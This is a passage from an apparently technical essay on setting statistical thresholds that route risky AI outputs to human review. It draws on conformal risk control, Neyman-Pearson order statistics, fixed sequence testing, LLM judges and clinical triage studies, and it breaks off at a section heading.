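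The chest-pain literature mostly calls these figures "miss rates", but the emergency surveys ask about the risk for a patient who goes home, which corresponds to the false omission rate. The two rates differ widely in *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, a study of four risk scores. Two of the scores met the usual 1% standard, with events in 0.96% and 0.70% of the patients they cleared. Yet depending on the score, 3% to 9% of the patients who had an event would have been classified as low-risk. A company that capped its miss rate at the doctors' 1% would be setting a much stricter limit than they had in mind.

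### The case for a hard cap

One reason to set a cap, rather than review every output above the break-even risk, is that losses are hard to price. Suppose an organisation's managers agree that a review costs $2 but put the cost of a bad answer anywhere from $150 to $1,500. Moving from the lowest estimate to the highest cuts the break-even risk from 1.3% to 0.13%, the threshold from 50 to 15, and the number of misses from 30 to two. Medicine has had this problem for decades. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers still disagree about how to determine the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, which also varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh risks and benefits.

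The next premise is that people under pressure change cost estimates that are uncertain. If the review queue grows too long, a manager can revise the cost of a bad answer from $400 to $150. The threshold rises to 50, the queue halves, and nobody can show that $150 is wrong. The evidence from chest pain fits this premise, although there the pressure leads to more testing. A doctor who misses a heart attack may face a lawsuit, while the patient bears most of the harm of an unnecessary test, so the doctor has a reason to set the cost of a miss too high. A manager who has to pay the reviewers has a reason to set it too low. A manager can also loosen a cap, but must then change a number that other people know.

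Finally, outsiders can audit a cap by taking a set of outputs with known flaws, counting how many the rule released, and comparing the result with the cap. They can't use a count of misses to show that $400 was the wrong price. The study of four risk scores is an example of such an audit. Two scores met the 1% standard and two did not (1.2% and 1.5%). The study also shows that a verdict based on few cases can depend on a single one. The score at 0.96% had four events among 416 cleared patients, and a fifth event would have put it over the cap.

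If these premises hold, an organisation should fix the cap first and then find the rule that meets it with the fewest reviews. The premise about pressure is the weakest, because none of these studies compares organisations that use caps with those that use prices.

### Objections to a cap

A miss-rate cap doesn't adjust for the cost of reviews, so the company should consider that cost when it chooses the cap. It should then repeat the break-even calculation at set dates, say once a year, instead of whenever the queue is long. Repeating it matters most when the AI improves. Suppose the company's assistant gets ten times better, so that only 20 of 10,000 answers are flawed, spread over the scores as before. To keep its miss rate at 5%, the company must still review 4,000 answers, but the 2,000 with scores between 30 and 50 now contain only two flawed ones. Finding each of those two costs $2,000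 and saves $400. Even with regular recalculation, the company will sometimes pay for reviews that cost more than they save between those dates.

Another objection is that any figure is partly arbitrary. The clinicians in Las Vegas chose limits from 0.01% to 4%, and the measured risk depends on what counts as an event. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the patients whom doctors had discharged had a major cardiac event, but only 0.5% died or had a heart attack or an emergency procedure to restore blood flow. Figures can also change when later papers repeat them. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* (Harskamp, Kleton and colleagues, 2021) reports that most doctors in the Dutch survey, by the same group, would accept missing 0.5% to 2.5% of cases, but the original reported 0.1% to 1.0%.

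Replacing the cap with a price does not remove the arbitrariness, because someone still has to choose the price. The break-even calculation can help rule out some caps. If the managers agree that a bad answer costs between $200 and $600, the table of implied prices points to a cap of 5%, and caps of 1% and 15% are hard to defend. Somebody still has to choose within the remaining range, and the 2018 Dutch paper argues that science cannot settle this question. It also favors including people outside medicine in the discussion.

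Tightening the cap adds the most human review when the cap is already low. The 2021 study applied a simplified HEART score, without the blood test, to 664 patients who saw an out-of-hours doctor for chest pain. Within six weeks, 32 of them had a major cardiac event.

| Refer patients who score | Patients referred | Events missed | Extra referrals per extra event found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 37 | 20 | 3 |
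| 4 or more | 137 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 224 | 5 | 22 |
| 2 or more | 332 | 1 | 27 |
| 1 or more | 501 | 0 | 169 |

The last row depends on a single patient, so 169 is a rough figure, but the general pattern matches the company's data. The limit of 50 unnecessary referrals per case would allow a threshold of 2 but not 1. The researchers nevertheless thought a threshold of 2 led to too many referrals, which is a reason to be careful with tolerances people state in a survey.

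The rise in human reviews is a good argument against a cap near zero, which would usually mean sending everything to people. It is a weaker argument against caps in general, because the point where the number of reviews jumps is a sensible place to set one. A better score also lets a tight cap work with fewer reviews. When the researchers added points for the doctor's "sense of alarm", the score missed three events with 186 referrals, while the simpler score had missed five with 224. They inferred the alarm from what the doctor had done, such as calling an ambulance, so much of this gain may come from the doctor's own decision to refer.

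### Working with a fixed review budget

Many organisations cannot choose their review load because they have a fixed number of reviewers. Muric and Minton's two-threshold framework is designed for this case and looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results with the reviews available. To get the most correct decisions, Muric and Minton show that people should review the outputs whose probability *p* of needing to be blocked is closest to 0.5. Without a review, the system releases an output with *p* below 0.5 and is wrong with probability *p*, or blocks one with *p* above 0.5 and is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. A review removes this chance of error, which is largest when *p* is near 0.5.

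Reviewing the outputs whose risk is closest to 50% treats a miss and a wrongly blocked output as equally bad. With the company's prices, releasing an answer that has a probability *p* of being bad costs *p* × $400 on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × $20. The two are equal at a risk of about 4.8%, where a review saves $19. At a risk of 50%, the system would block the answer, and a review would save only $10. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on answers with a risk near 4.8%, which are probably fine.

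Muric and Minton also measured how F1 changes with the review budget. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true positives found. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, the best thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases, and further reviews added less and less. For their own system, which decides whether two records describe the same thing, they estimate an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. But they had no correct answers for those records, so the estimate depends on the system's probabilities being accurate.

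An organisation can use such estimates to see how many reviews a cap will require before adopting it. If staff can't manage that many, the organisation can hire more people, give the AI less work or hold answers back until someone has read them. It can also raise the cap, but then it has to admit that it is accepting more misses.

With a fixed budget, it also matters which outputs the reviewers can do something about. Park and colleagues rank answers by "review value":

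review value = risk × chance of a clear fix × severity ÷ cost of review

This is close to the break-even calculation, but each answer has its own loss and chance of success. For example, two answers might cost the same to review. One is 90% likely to be wrong because it overstates how widely a finding applies. The other is 40% likely to contain a wrong number that the reviewer could correct from the source table. On the scales that Park and colleagues use, the first scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16 and the second 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.40, so the second goes to review first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

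In their test, this ranking found more repairable errors but fewer that were harder to fix. The value-based queue included nearly all the wrong numbers and none of the overstated findings. The severity-weighted share of errors that nobody reviewed rose from 55% to 67%. The advantage also depends on scales that the researchers set by hand, and it disappeared when they raised the values used for the chance of a clear fix by 0.2.

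Their measure of success gives no credit to a reviewer who stops a bad answer without repairing it. This is a serious omission for the company, because a customer is usually better off with a late answer than a wrong one. So it makes sense to let risk decide which answers need review and to use review value only to order the queue. The 90% answer may then wait behind easier ones, but it stays with the staff until someone has dealt with it.

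## Setting a threshold from a labelled sample

After choosing a cap, an organisation has to find a threshold that keeps to it on outputs nobody has checked yet. It sets the threshold using a labelled sample, a set of past outputs that careful reviewers have sorted into flawed and sound. In the running example, the company has labelled one week's 10,000 answers and found 200 flawed ones. It wants to miss at most 5% of flawed answers from now on.

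### The threshold that just fits

The obvious method is to sort the 200 flawed answers by score and pick the highest threshold that leaves no more than ten of them (5%) below it. This gives the company its threshold of 30, which will probably miss more than 5% of the flawed ones among new answers.

The reason is where the next flawed answer's score is likely to fall. The 200 sorted scores leave 201 gaps: one below the lowest score, one above the highest, and 199 in between. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. The threshold sits at the eleventh-lowest score, so eleven gaps lie below it, and the chance of a miss is 11/201, or 5.5%. That figure is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. The true miss rate of the company's own threshold could be lower or higher, and there is a 58% chance that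 it is above 5%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases from the class they wanted to protect. For each data set, they set a threshold that just met a 5% cap on the error rate for that class within the sample. Only about half of the thresholds met the cap on the whole population. Five-fold cross-validation, which computes the error separately on five parts of the sample and averages the results, did no better.

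The overshoot can be larger when someone searches many thresholds for the best one. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, trained a model to judge whether a contract clause satisfies a compliance rule. The system accepts clauses with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. Atri tried a 20 by 20 grid of threshold pairs on validation data and kept the pair that decided the most clauses automatically with at most 2% error. In a version of the model that gave extra weight to the rare clauses that satisfy a rule, the error among automatic decisions was 0% on the validation data and 3.18% on the test data. In the unweighted version, it rose from 0.17% to 1.15%, still within the limit.

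A rise from 0% to 3% is probably too large for threshold choice alone to explain, because two thresholds can fit only a limited amount of noise. The test clauses may also have been harder for the model. Human review did not help either. Without any review, the weighted model would have been wrong on 3.02% of the test clauses, slightly below its error rate on the clauses it decided without review. Only about 0.6% of the clauses satisfy their rule, so a system that rejected every clause unread would have met the 2% limit.

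### Conformal risk control

The simplest repair is to add one imaginary miss to the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the general rule. Each of *n* labelled cases has a loss between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the loss can only fall as the rule becomes stricter. The method picks the least strict setting that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × (average loss in the sample) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

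where *α* is the cap. For a miss rate, the cases are the flawed outputs, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and *B* is 1. With *M* misses among *F* flawed outputs, the condition becomes:

(*M* + 1) / (*F* + 1) ≤ *α*

The company has 200 flawed answers and a cap of 5%. Nine misses give 10/201, or 4.98%, which is within the cap, but ten give 11/201, or 5.47%. The method therefore allows nine misses, so the threshold moves from the eleventh-lowest flawed score to the tenth-lowest.

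The company wants a threshold that misses at most 5% of 201 flawed answers, the 200 it has and the next one. It doesn't know the next answer's score, so it assumes the worst and counts that answer as a miss. A threshold that meets the 5% limit under this assumption is at least as strict as the one the company would choose if it knew all 201 scores. The new answer is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its chance of being a miss is at most 5%. This holds however good the score is and however its values are distributed, but it requires new answers to come from the same source as the sample, which can stop being true after deployment.

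The method also sets a threshold that is not much stricter than necessary. Under mild conditions the expected loss is at least *α* − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which is 4.0% here. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, checked it on another 781, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87%, close to the target, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so a large share of the individual runs must have been above 10%.

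For the company, the nine-miss threshold gives an average miss rate of almost exactly 5%, but there is a 45% chance that the true miss rate is above 5% and about a 1 in 20 chance that it is above 7.7%. This is acceptable for an organisation that draws a fresh sample and resets its threshold every week, because the good and bad weeks average out, but one that keeps the same threshold for a year could have a miss rate above 5% for the whole year.

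Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used conformal risk control to decide which answers to mathematics problems a language model should submit. Their loss is 1 if the model submits a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, averaged over all problems, including those the model leaves unanswered. With *n* labelled problems, they compute *j* = (*n* + 1) × *α*, rounded down, and allow at most *j* − 1 wrong submissions in the sample. This is the rule above in another form. On a hard set of problems, with a target of 6.5%, wrong submissions by an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%. On an easier set they were 7.1%, slightly above the target, which can happen because the guarantee applies only to the average.

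On the hard set, the model answered about 22% of the problems, and roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. Chen and Li note that their limit differs from an error rate among submitted answers. The company likewise has to apply the formula to its 200 flawed answers, not to all 10,000, because only 2% of the 10,000 are flawed and a 5% cap would be met without any review.

### A threshold with a stated confidence

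To be fairly sure that its own threshold meets the cap, the company needs a stricter rule. Neyman-Pearson classification is a branch of statistics that limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. Tong and colleagues designed a procedure for it that works with any score. It takes the cap *α* and a tolerance *δ*, the accepted chance that the true miss rate is above the cap. For triage, the steps are:

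1. Set aside flawed outputs that played no part in building the score.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each possible number of misses *M*, calculate the chance that a rule with a true miss rate of exactly *α* would miss *M* or fewer of the *F* flawed outputs.
4. Take the largest *M* for which this chance is at most *δ*, and put the threshold at the next flawed score above those misses.

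The sorted scores are known as order statistics. The chance in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. It is the sum, over *j* = 0, 1, …, *M*, of

*C*(*F*, *j*) × *α*^*j* × (1 − *α*)^(*F* − *j*)

where *C*(*F*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* outputs from *F*. With 200 flawed answers and a 5% cap, the sum is 2.6% for four misses and 6.2% for five. At 95% confidence, then, the company may allow four misses, fewer than half as many as under conformal risk control.

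| Method | Misses allowed among 200 | Average miss rate on new outputs | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just fitting the cap | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Order statistics, 95% confidence | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

These figures assume that no two scores are equal. Ties at the threshold add reviews but don't endanger the cap.

The extra confidence requires more reviews. Eight flawed answers in the company's sample scored between 15 and 30, among 2,500 answers in that range. If both groups are spread evenly over the range, allowing nine misses lowers the threshold to about 28 and raises the review load from 40% to about 43%. Allowing four lowers the threshold to about 18 and raises the load to about 60%. Going from 40% to 60% adds 2,000 reviews a week, which cost $4,000 at $2 each and prevent about six misses, worth $2,400 at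 the company's price of $400 each. The company therefore spends more than the break-even risk justifies, in return for extra confidence that its limit holds.

Part of that cost comes from the small sample. With 1,000 flawed answers, the method allows 38 misses, or 3.8%, and the review load would fall from 60% to about 48%. That would save about 1,250 reviews, or $2,500, a week. But at a base rate of 2%, finding another 800 flawed answers means labelling about 40,000 more answers. If each label costs as much as a review, the company would spend $80,000 on labelling and recover it in 32 weeks.

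Several caps can hold at once if each has its own sample. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, extends the order-statistic method to classes ranked by severity. For each class, the user sets a cap and a tolerance for the error of placing a case in too mild a class. The package then sets the thresholds one after another. An organisation could use it to set a stricter cap on misses for dangerous errors than for minor ones, if it has enough examples of both.

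### Count the flawed outputs

For a rule with no misses in the sample, the binomial sum has a single term, and the condition becomes:

(1 − *α*)^*F* ≤ *δ*

For a 5% cap at 95% confidence, *F* must be at least 59, because 0.95 to the power 59 is 4.8% and 0.95 to the power 58 is 5.1%. For a 1% cap, it must be at least 299. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that no smaller *F* is enough, because if the strictest threshold the sample can supply does not give the required confidence, no looser one can. With fewer than 59 flawed answers, the company would have to send everything to people or accept a weaker promise than a 5% cap at 95% confidence.

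Conformal risk control needs fewer labelled flawed outputs because its guarantee is weaker. With no misses in the sample, 19 are enough for a 5% cap and 99 for a 1% cap.

| Flawed outputs in sample | Outputs to label at a 2% base rate | 5% cap: misses allowed on average / at 95% confidence | 1% cap: misses allowed on average / at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,950 | 2 / 0 | no threshold / no threshold |
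| 200 | 10,000 | 9 / 4 | 1 / no threshold |
| 299 | 14,950 | 14 / 8 | 2 / 0 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 49 / 38 | 9 / 4 |

These formulas don't use the total number of outputs, because a sound answer can't be a miss and labelling more of them adds no information about the miss rate. The primary-care study of lung clots therefore provides only 41 cases for estimating the miss rate. Even if the rule had missed none of them, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would have been 7%. The study of unread exams included 114,229 mammograms, but only the 864 that showed cancer count towards the estimate. That is enough to support a 1% cap if the rule misses no more than three.

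A good AI system is harder to certify than a bad one because the sample has to contain enough flawed outputs. If the company's assistant improves until only 20 answers in 10,000 are flawed, the company has to label about 29,500 answers to find 59 flawed ones, and about 149,500 to find 299. The sample also has to cover both tiers.

The same arithmetic applies to any subgroup with its own cap. The company's sample contains 20 dangerous answers. Even if its rule caught all 20, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the rule misses less than about 14% of dangerous answers.

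Flawed outputs used to build the score don't count either. A model usually does better on the cases it was trained on, so a threshold set on those cases looks safer than it is. Tong and colleagues therefore split the flawed cases in half, training the score on one half and setting the threshold on the other, so a company that starts with 400 flawed answers has 200 left for the threshold. People can overfit without training anything, for example by rewording a judge model's instructions until it catches every flaw in the sample.

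### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Both methods above require that raising the threshold never reduces the number of misses. The false omission rate, which is the share of flawed answers in the low-risk tier, can fall when the threshold rises, for example if the newly released answers are all sound. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a rate can fall in this way, conformal risk control can exceed its risk limit by almost any amount.

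A third method avoids the problem by testing each threshold separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled sample.
2. For each one, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above the cap.
3. Calculate a p-value, the chance of a result at least this good if the error rate were exactly at the cap.
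4. Accept a threshold only if its p-value is small enough to reject that assumption.

Deciding what "small enough" means is difficult because each test has a chance *δ* of passing a bad threshold, and a company that tries a hundred thresholds takes that risk a hundred times. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides *δ* by the number of tests, which makes each test much harder to pass.

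Fixed sequence testing avoids the correction. The company tests the safest threshold first, moves on to the next safest, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a threshold that breaks the cap only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most *δ*, however many thresholds come later. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the procedure to lists of recommendations, starting with lists so short that they certainly meet the limit on bad items and lengthening them until a test fails.

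Suppose the company lists seven thresholds, from 12 to 30 in steps of three, and counts the misses among its 200 flawed answers at the first five:

| Threshold | Misses | p-value for a 5% cap | Fixed order (pass at 5%) | Bonferroni (pass at 0.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.04% | pass | pass |
| 15 | 2 | 0.2% | pass | pass |
| 18 | 4 | 2.6% | pass | fail |
| 21 | 5 | 6.2% | fail, stop | fail |
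| 24 | 7 | 21% | not tested | fail |

The fixed order gives a threshold of 18, which allows four misses, as the order-statistic method does. The Bonferroni correction gives 15, which adds about 500 reviews a week. If the company had listed 100 thresholds instead of seven, Bonferroni would allow only one miss, while the fixed order would still allow four.

The company can choose any order, as long as it does so without looking at the labelled sample. The only harm from a poor order is unnecessary reviews, because the procedure may stop early. The method therefore suits rules with two thresholds, one for release and one for blocking. The company can test pairs of thresholds along a path that it fixed in advance. The method also handles fractional losses, such as severity weights scaled between 0 and 1, but it then needs a p-value that assumes less about the data. For 200 flawed answers and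 a 5% cap, that p-value would allow three misses instead of four.

Testing many possible thresholds weakens the guarantee. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) filtered false claims out of AI-written descriptions of images. They had 400 labelled images with up to 50 claims each, and treated every distinct claim score as a possible threshold, up to 20,000 in all. They aimed for at most 10% false claims among those they kept, but after correcting for 20,000 tests, they could only guarantee at most 17%.

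Recent work also extends conformal risk control to error rates that can go down as well as up. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the average error still stays near the cap if the chosen threshold barely moves when one labelled case drops out of the sample. For the error among released outputs, the amount by which the average can exceed the cap is at most

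2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × *E*[*K*] / (*n* + 1)

where *K* is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted list when any one case drops out, and *E*[*K*] is its average over samples. With a 5% cap, 2,000 labelled outputs and an average *K* of ten, this comes to just under one percentage point, so a company that wants 5% should aim for about 4%. *K* is small when the score ranks outputs well, and large when the error rate hovers around the cap over a long stretch of the list. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar result for a fixed grid of thresholds. The guarantee holds approximately if the sample is large relative to the number of thresholds on the grid.

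### Language-model judges that pass on hard cases

When a language model acts as judge, its confidence in a verdict can serve as the score. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed sequence testing to judges that predict which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and then to a third if the second is also below its threshold. If none is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and an organisation could send the case to human reviewers.

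They found that the judges' stated confidence was too high, even for OpenAI's GPT-4. They therefore showed the model a few past choices by one human annotator, asked it to predict that person's verdict, and repeated this for up to five annotators. The model's confidence is the average over these predictions, so it falls when the predicted verdicts differ. To set the thresholds, they used 500 labelled pairs, started at a confidence of 0.999 and worked downwards. At each step they calculated the highest disagreement rate compatible with the sample, and they stopped when it rose above the limit. They accepted a 10% chance of failure overall and divided it equally among the three models.

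The comparison with the threshold that just fits comes from 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Task and target | Method | Runs that met the target | Cases with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement with people | GPT-4, threshold that just fits | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| | Three models, fixed sequence testing | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, threshold that just fits | 54.4% | 60.9% |
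| | Three models, fixed sequence testing | 91.0% | 63.2% |

The threshold that just met the target on the labelled sample failed about half the time, as it did in the simulation by Tong and colleagues, while fixed sequence testing met its 90% guarantee. Fixed sequence testing also gave verdicts on about as many cases, though this may be partly due to the extra models rather than the testing procedure. The system mostly declined the right cases. Human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on cases it declined, compared with 90.2% on cases it decided.

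*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) deals with factual correctness rather than preferences. The judge first decides from its own knowledge whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, and if still unsure, it flags the case for human review. The researchers did not carry out that review, so the results exclude the flagged cases. They tested four judges on 2,000 questions from each of four question sets, with answers from two models. They repeated each test over 100 random splits, each using half the data to set the thresholds and half to test them. The targets ranged from 5% to 25% error among the verdicts the judge gave, at 95% confidence.

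The average error stayed at or below the target in every combination, but the number of verdicts the judge could give depended heavily on the questions. In one typical pairing, an 8-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target gave verdicts on 63% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but on only 4% in HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts. With a 5% target the shares were 12% and zero, and with a 20% target they were 100% and 74%. The judge could give verdicts on all the trivia questions at the 20% target because only 16% of those verdicts were wrong even without filtering.

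Web search accounts for much of the coverage. At the 20% target, the same judge could give verdicts on 7% of cases without search and 82% with it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

Badshah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these main results. They searched every pair of thresholds that the sample allowed, up to a million, and kept the pair that gave the most verdicts, without correcting for the search. With a Bonferroni correction, the 63% on TriviaQA falls to 1%, and at the 20% target HotpotQA falls from 74% to 30%. They argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the attainable share is closer to the uncorrected figure. They are probably right that Bonferroni exaggerates the problem. But their main evidence is that the average error over 100 splits stayed below the target, which can happen even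 when more than 5% of the splits exceed it. Jung and colleagues reported the share of runs that met the target, which tests the guarantee directly. Testing the pairs in an order fixed in advance would also have avoided the need for the correction.

Coverage also depends on how the sample is labelled. Badshah and colleagues mostly used another language model to decide whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. When they required an exact match with the reference instead, a larger judge's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero, because many correct answers with different wording counted as wrong.

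Both judge studies cap the error among the verdicts the system lets stand, which is closer to a false omission rate than to a miss rate. A judge that approved 9,000 of the company's answers, including half of the flawed ones, would meet even the strictest target in either study. Jung's study has no miss rate to measure because neither text in a pair has to be flawed.

The company can still cap the miss rate when it uses a judge. It would run the judge on the 200 flawed answers, turn each output into a single score for how likely the answer is to be flawed, and set the threshold from those scores. At 95% confidence it could again allow four misses among the 200, whichever model it used as the judge. A better judge would meet the same cap with fewer reviews.

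## When no threshold meets the cap

The search for a threshold can fail. Suppose 3,000 sound answers and 12 of the company's 200 flawed answers have a score of 0, the lowest possible. Any threshold above 0 releases all 12 flawed answers, a miss rate of at least 6%, and a threshold of 0 releases nothing. At 95% confidence, five flawed answers with a score of 0 would cause the same problem, because the order-statistic method allows only four misses among 200.

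A capped rule needs a third possible result, besides "release" and "review", for when no threshold meets the cap. This result is full deferral, which means withdrawing the low-risk tier and sending every output to people until new evidence supports a threshold.

Small models often have no threshold that meets a strict cap. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven models answer multiple-choice questions from two test sets and state their confidence in each answer. Using 200 labelled questions per set, Shen looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among released answers at or below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test set had such a threshold, and none had one when the cap was 10%. Shen considers it a feature that the method can return no threshold,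 since a system that always returns one may release the work of models that should not act alone.

Finding no threshold that meets the cap doesn't prove that the model is bad. The best model in the study made 16 errors on one set of 200 questions, an error rate of 8% without any filtering. But a model with a true error rate of exactly 10% would do that well about one time in five. *READY or Not* allows for this by giving a rule that fails its test one of two verdicts, "not qualified" or "insufficient evidence", and more labelling can fix only the second.

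### A clinical agent with three steps

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, built full deferral into a triage rule for diagnoses. Their agent runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that a hospital can keep on its own computers. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The 1,605 cases came from four cohorts:

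- MIRA-v2: 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions
- CDM: 599 cases of acute abdominal pain
- VivaBench: 274 cases from nine groups of specialties
- liver: 181 patients with one of two types of liver cancer, whose written records the model read without any questioning

The score measures whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. When the agent is ready to submit, the system hides its reasoning and diagnosis and shows the same model only the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging. The model has five possible answers, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The system reads the probability of each answer directly from the model, corrects for the model's bias towards certain answers when it has no evidence, and takes the weighted average. For example, probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the answers worth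 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a score of 0.875. A high score means low risk, so the rule releases cases at or above the threshold.

On MIRA-v2, 84.0% of all diagnoses were correct, compared with 98.91% among the half with the highest evidence scores. Ranking cases by agreement between five separate consultations did as well but needed five times the computing. Ranking them by the probability the model assigned to the words of its own diagnosis gave only 89.8%. When asked to write down a probability from 0 to 1, the model answered 1.0 or 0.95 in over 60% of cases, so most cases were tied. To keep 98% of released diagnoses correct, a hospital using those written probabilities could release 40% to 60% of cases, depending on how it broke the ties, compared with 59.5% using the evidence score. All these shares are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same cases.

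The triage rule fixes the release share at 50% in advance and then works through three steps on a labelled sample:

1. **One run.** Put the threshold where half the cases would go out. Release them if a lower bound on the share of correct diagnoses among them is at least 95%.
2. **Five runs.** Otherwise, repeat each consultation five times, take the most common diagnosis, rank cases by how well the runs agree, and make the same check.
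3. **Full deferral.** If that fails too, send every case to a clinician.

The lower bound is the one-sided Wilson bound. With *m* released cases in the sample, a share *p* of them correct, and *z* = 1.645 for 95% confidence, it is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*m*) − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/(4*m*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*)

Even with no errors, the sample needs at least 52 released cases for the Wilson lower bound to reach 95%. One error in 60 gives 92.9%, which fails, and three errors in 150 give 95.1%, which just passes. The Wilson bound is an approximation that makes passing slightly too easy. The exact binomial calculation requires at least 59 cases and would allow only two errors in 150. Checking two steps on the same sample also raises the chance of wrongly passing a rule to as much as 10%. Correcting for this raises the Wilson minimum from 52 to 73.

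Qiu and colleagues fixed the release share because searching the sample for the largest share that passed made the rule fail much more often on new cases. With a fixed share, a hospital may defer everything even when a release share of 30% would have passed.

### Results in the four cohorts

The researchers randomly split each cohort into a labelled sample and a test set 200 times. The table shows the outcome of releasing half of each whole cohort after one run, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the share of random splits in which the rule ended in full deferral.

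| Cohort | Wrong diagnoses | Misses among released | False omission rate | Miss rate | Full deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2 | 88 of 551 | 3 of 276 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1% |
| CDM | 111 of 599 | 10 of 300 | 3.3% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| VivaBench | 142 of 274 | 61 of 137 | 44.5% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Liver, full records | 14 of 181 | 1 of 91 | 1.1% | 7.1% | 72% |
| Liver, no radiologists' conclusions | 25 of 181 | 5 of 91 | 5.5% | 20.0% | 98.5% |
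| Liver, no imaging reports | 38 of 181 | 14 of 91 | 15.4% | 36.8% | 100% |

The 95% target is a 5% cap on the false omission rate. On MIRA-v2 it would have allowed 13 misses among the 276 released cases, or 15% of all wrong diagnoses, so the 3.4% miss rate is due more to a good score than to a strict cap.

On CDM, 96.67% of the released diagnoses were correct after one run, too close to 95% for a sample of 300 cases to confirm that accuracy exceeded it. Only 35 of the 200 splits passed at this step. Five runs raised accuracy to 99%, and another 164 splits passed. The remaining split deferred every case. In seven splits, the rule passed its check but accuracy on the test set was below 95%.

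VivaBench failed even though the researchers lowered the target to 90% for it. The liver cohort failed mostly because it had too few cases. Its sample of 120 patients has 60 released cases, so one error is enough to fail. The whole cohort had one error among its 91 released cases, so the result depended largely on whether that patient was in the sample. The high score is also less impressive than it looks, because every released case was the more common of the two cancers, and a search for cancer terms in the radiology reports was as accurate as the model over the whole cohort. Misses rose from one to five when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, and to 14 when they removed all the imaging reports.

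The random splits test how much the result depends on how the patients are divided, but every split reuses the same patients. One small model both played the patient and judged whether the diagnoses were correct, although a larger model agreed with 99.5% of its judgements on MIRA-v2. Nobody has yet tried the rule on new patients in a working hospital.

### Why a 98% target failed

Raising the target from 95% to 98% made the rule defer every case in 85.5% of splits on MIRA-v2 and 88.5% on CDM. On MIRA-v2 this happened even though 98.91% of the released diagnoses were correct. With 300 labelled cases, 150 count towards the check. The Wilson lower bound is 98.2% if all 150 are correct and 97.1% if one is wrong, so the rule could meet the 98% target only with no errors.

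MIRA-v2 had three errors among its released cases, and a random sample of 300 of the 551 cases leaves out all three only about 9% of the time. The five-run step gives the rule a second chance, which is about as unlikely to succeed. A rule this accurate would need roughly 1,300 labelled cases for an even chance of passing. A hospital that wants a 98% target has to plan for that many, or it will pay for the labelling and probably still end up in full deferral.

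### When repeating the work helps

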